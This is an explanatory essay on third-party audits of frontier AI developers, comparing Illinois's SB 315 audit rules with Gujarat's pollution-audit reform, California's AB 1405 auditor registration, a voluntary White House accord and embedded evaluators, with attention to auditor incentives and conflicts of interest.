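Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later. Under the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.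 Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied.

The table sets the Act's section on audits beside the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
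| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Payment for a favourable report | Plants could arrange it | Fixed fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Forbidden |
| Level of the fee | Often below the cost of the work | Set to cover the work | Left to the parties |
| Random re-checks | None | One reading in five | None in the audit section |
| Limit on rehiring | Three years in a row | New assignment each year | None in the audit section |
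| Who receives the report | Plant and regulator | Plant and regulator | Developer in full, public and state with redactions |

Illinois's rules for selecting and paying auditors resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. They go further in one respect, by forbidding a developer to make any payment, or the size of any payment, depend on what the auditor finds. The Act also bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. The same section allows ordinary fees, so that bar can't cover the auditor's hope of being hired again.

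Suppose an auditor charges a developer $500,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for four more years. The Act protects this year's fee if she writes a critical report, but the developer can hire someone else next year, so she has $2 million in future fees at stake. She may find it hard to replace the client because few developers are large enough to need these audits. Auditors in Gujarat skewed their readings even though they could turn to hundreds of other plants.

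The Act gives auditors better access than many have had. A developer must show them everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it may require them to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must list any departures from the rules, the methods used and the auditor's conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

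The state sees less than the regulator in Gujarat did. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The developer may redact the report only for purposes such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions where it can. Still, an agency re-checking an auditor's work would have to start with a copy redacted by the audited company.

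Illinois could add parts of the Gujarat reform without rewriting its other rules. The state could assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that developers pay into. The ban on results-based pay applies only to the developer, so the fund could also pay a bonus for accuracy. Annual reassignment might work poorly for AI developers, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing.

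California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), and its title now refers to the registration of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version, which required auditors to enrol with a state agency and set minimum standards for any AI audits that other state laws might require. Registration is similar to the certificates that auditors in Gujarat already needed under the old rules. It can keep out unqualified auditors, and it gives the others something to lose. But a regulator can revoke a registration over false reports only if it finds out which reports are false, and Gujarat's regulator rarely could until someone took the readings again.

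The federal arrangement is looser. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so a company can drop an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes without breaking the law.

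In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Evaluators who are there all year can see tests that annual visitors would miss, and the developer has less chance to prepare for them. They also depend more on the developer. Bazerman and his co-authors, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's affairs. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can overcome much of this bias, but there the auditor's next assignment didn't depend on the plant. A laboratory that chooses, pays and can dismiss its own embedded evaluators would have to give up some of those powers to reproduce that condition.

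Model evaluators' work would also be harder to re-check than chemists'. Two chemists who sample the same pipe a few days apart should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one of them is lying. Two evaluators who ask whether a model is safe to release may disagree honestly, because they ran different tests or set different thresholds for safety. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator could teach the first to predict her colleague's opinion. The state could instead re-run a random sample of specific tests, such as how often a model completes a given cyberattack, and pay for accuracy on those.

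As with the untried supplier, if the evaluator warns against a model and the developer withholds it, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. If she approves it, a disaster may expose her mistake. An evaluator judged only on what happens after release therefore has a reason to be too cautious, while one who wants her contract renewed has a reason to be too lenient. These incentives may not cancel out.
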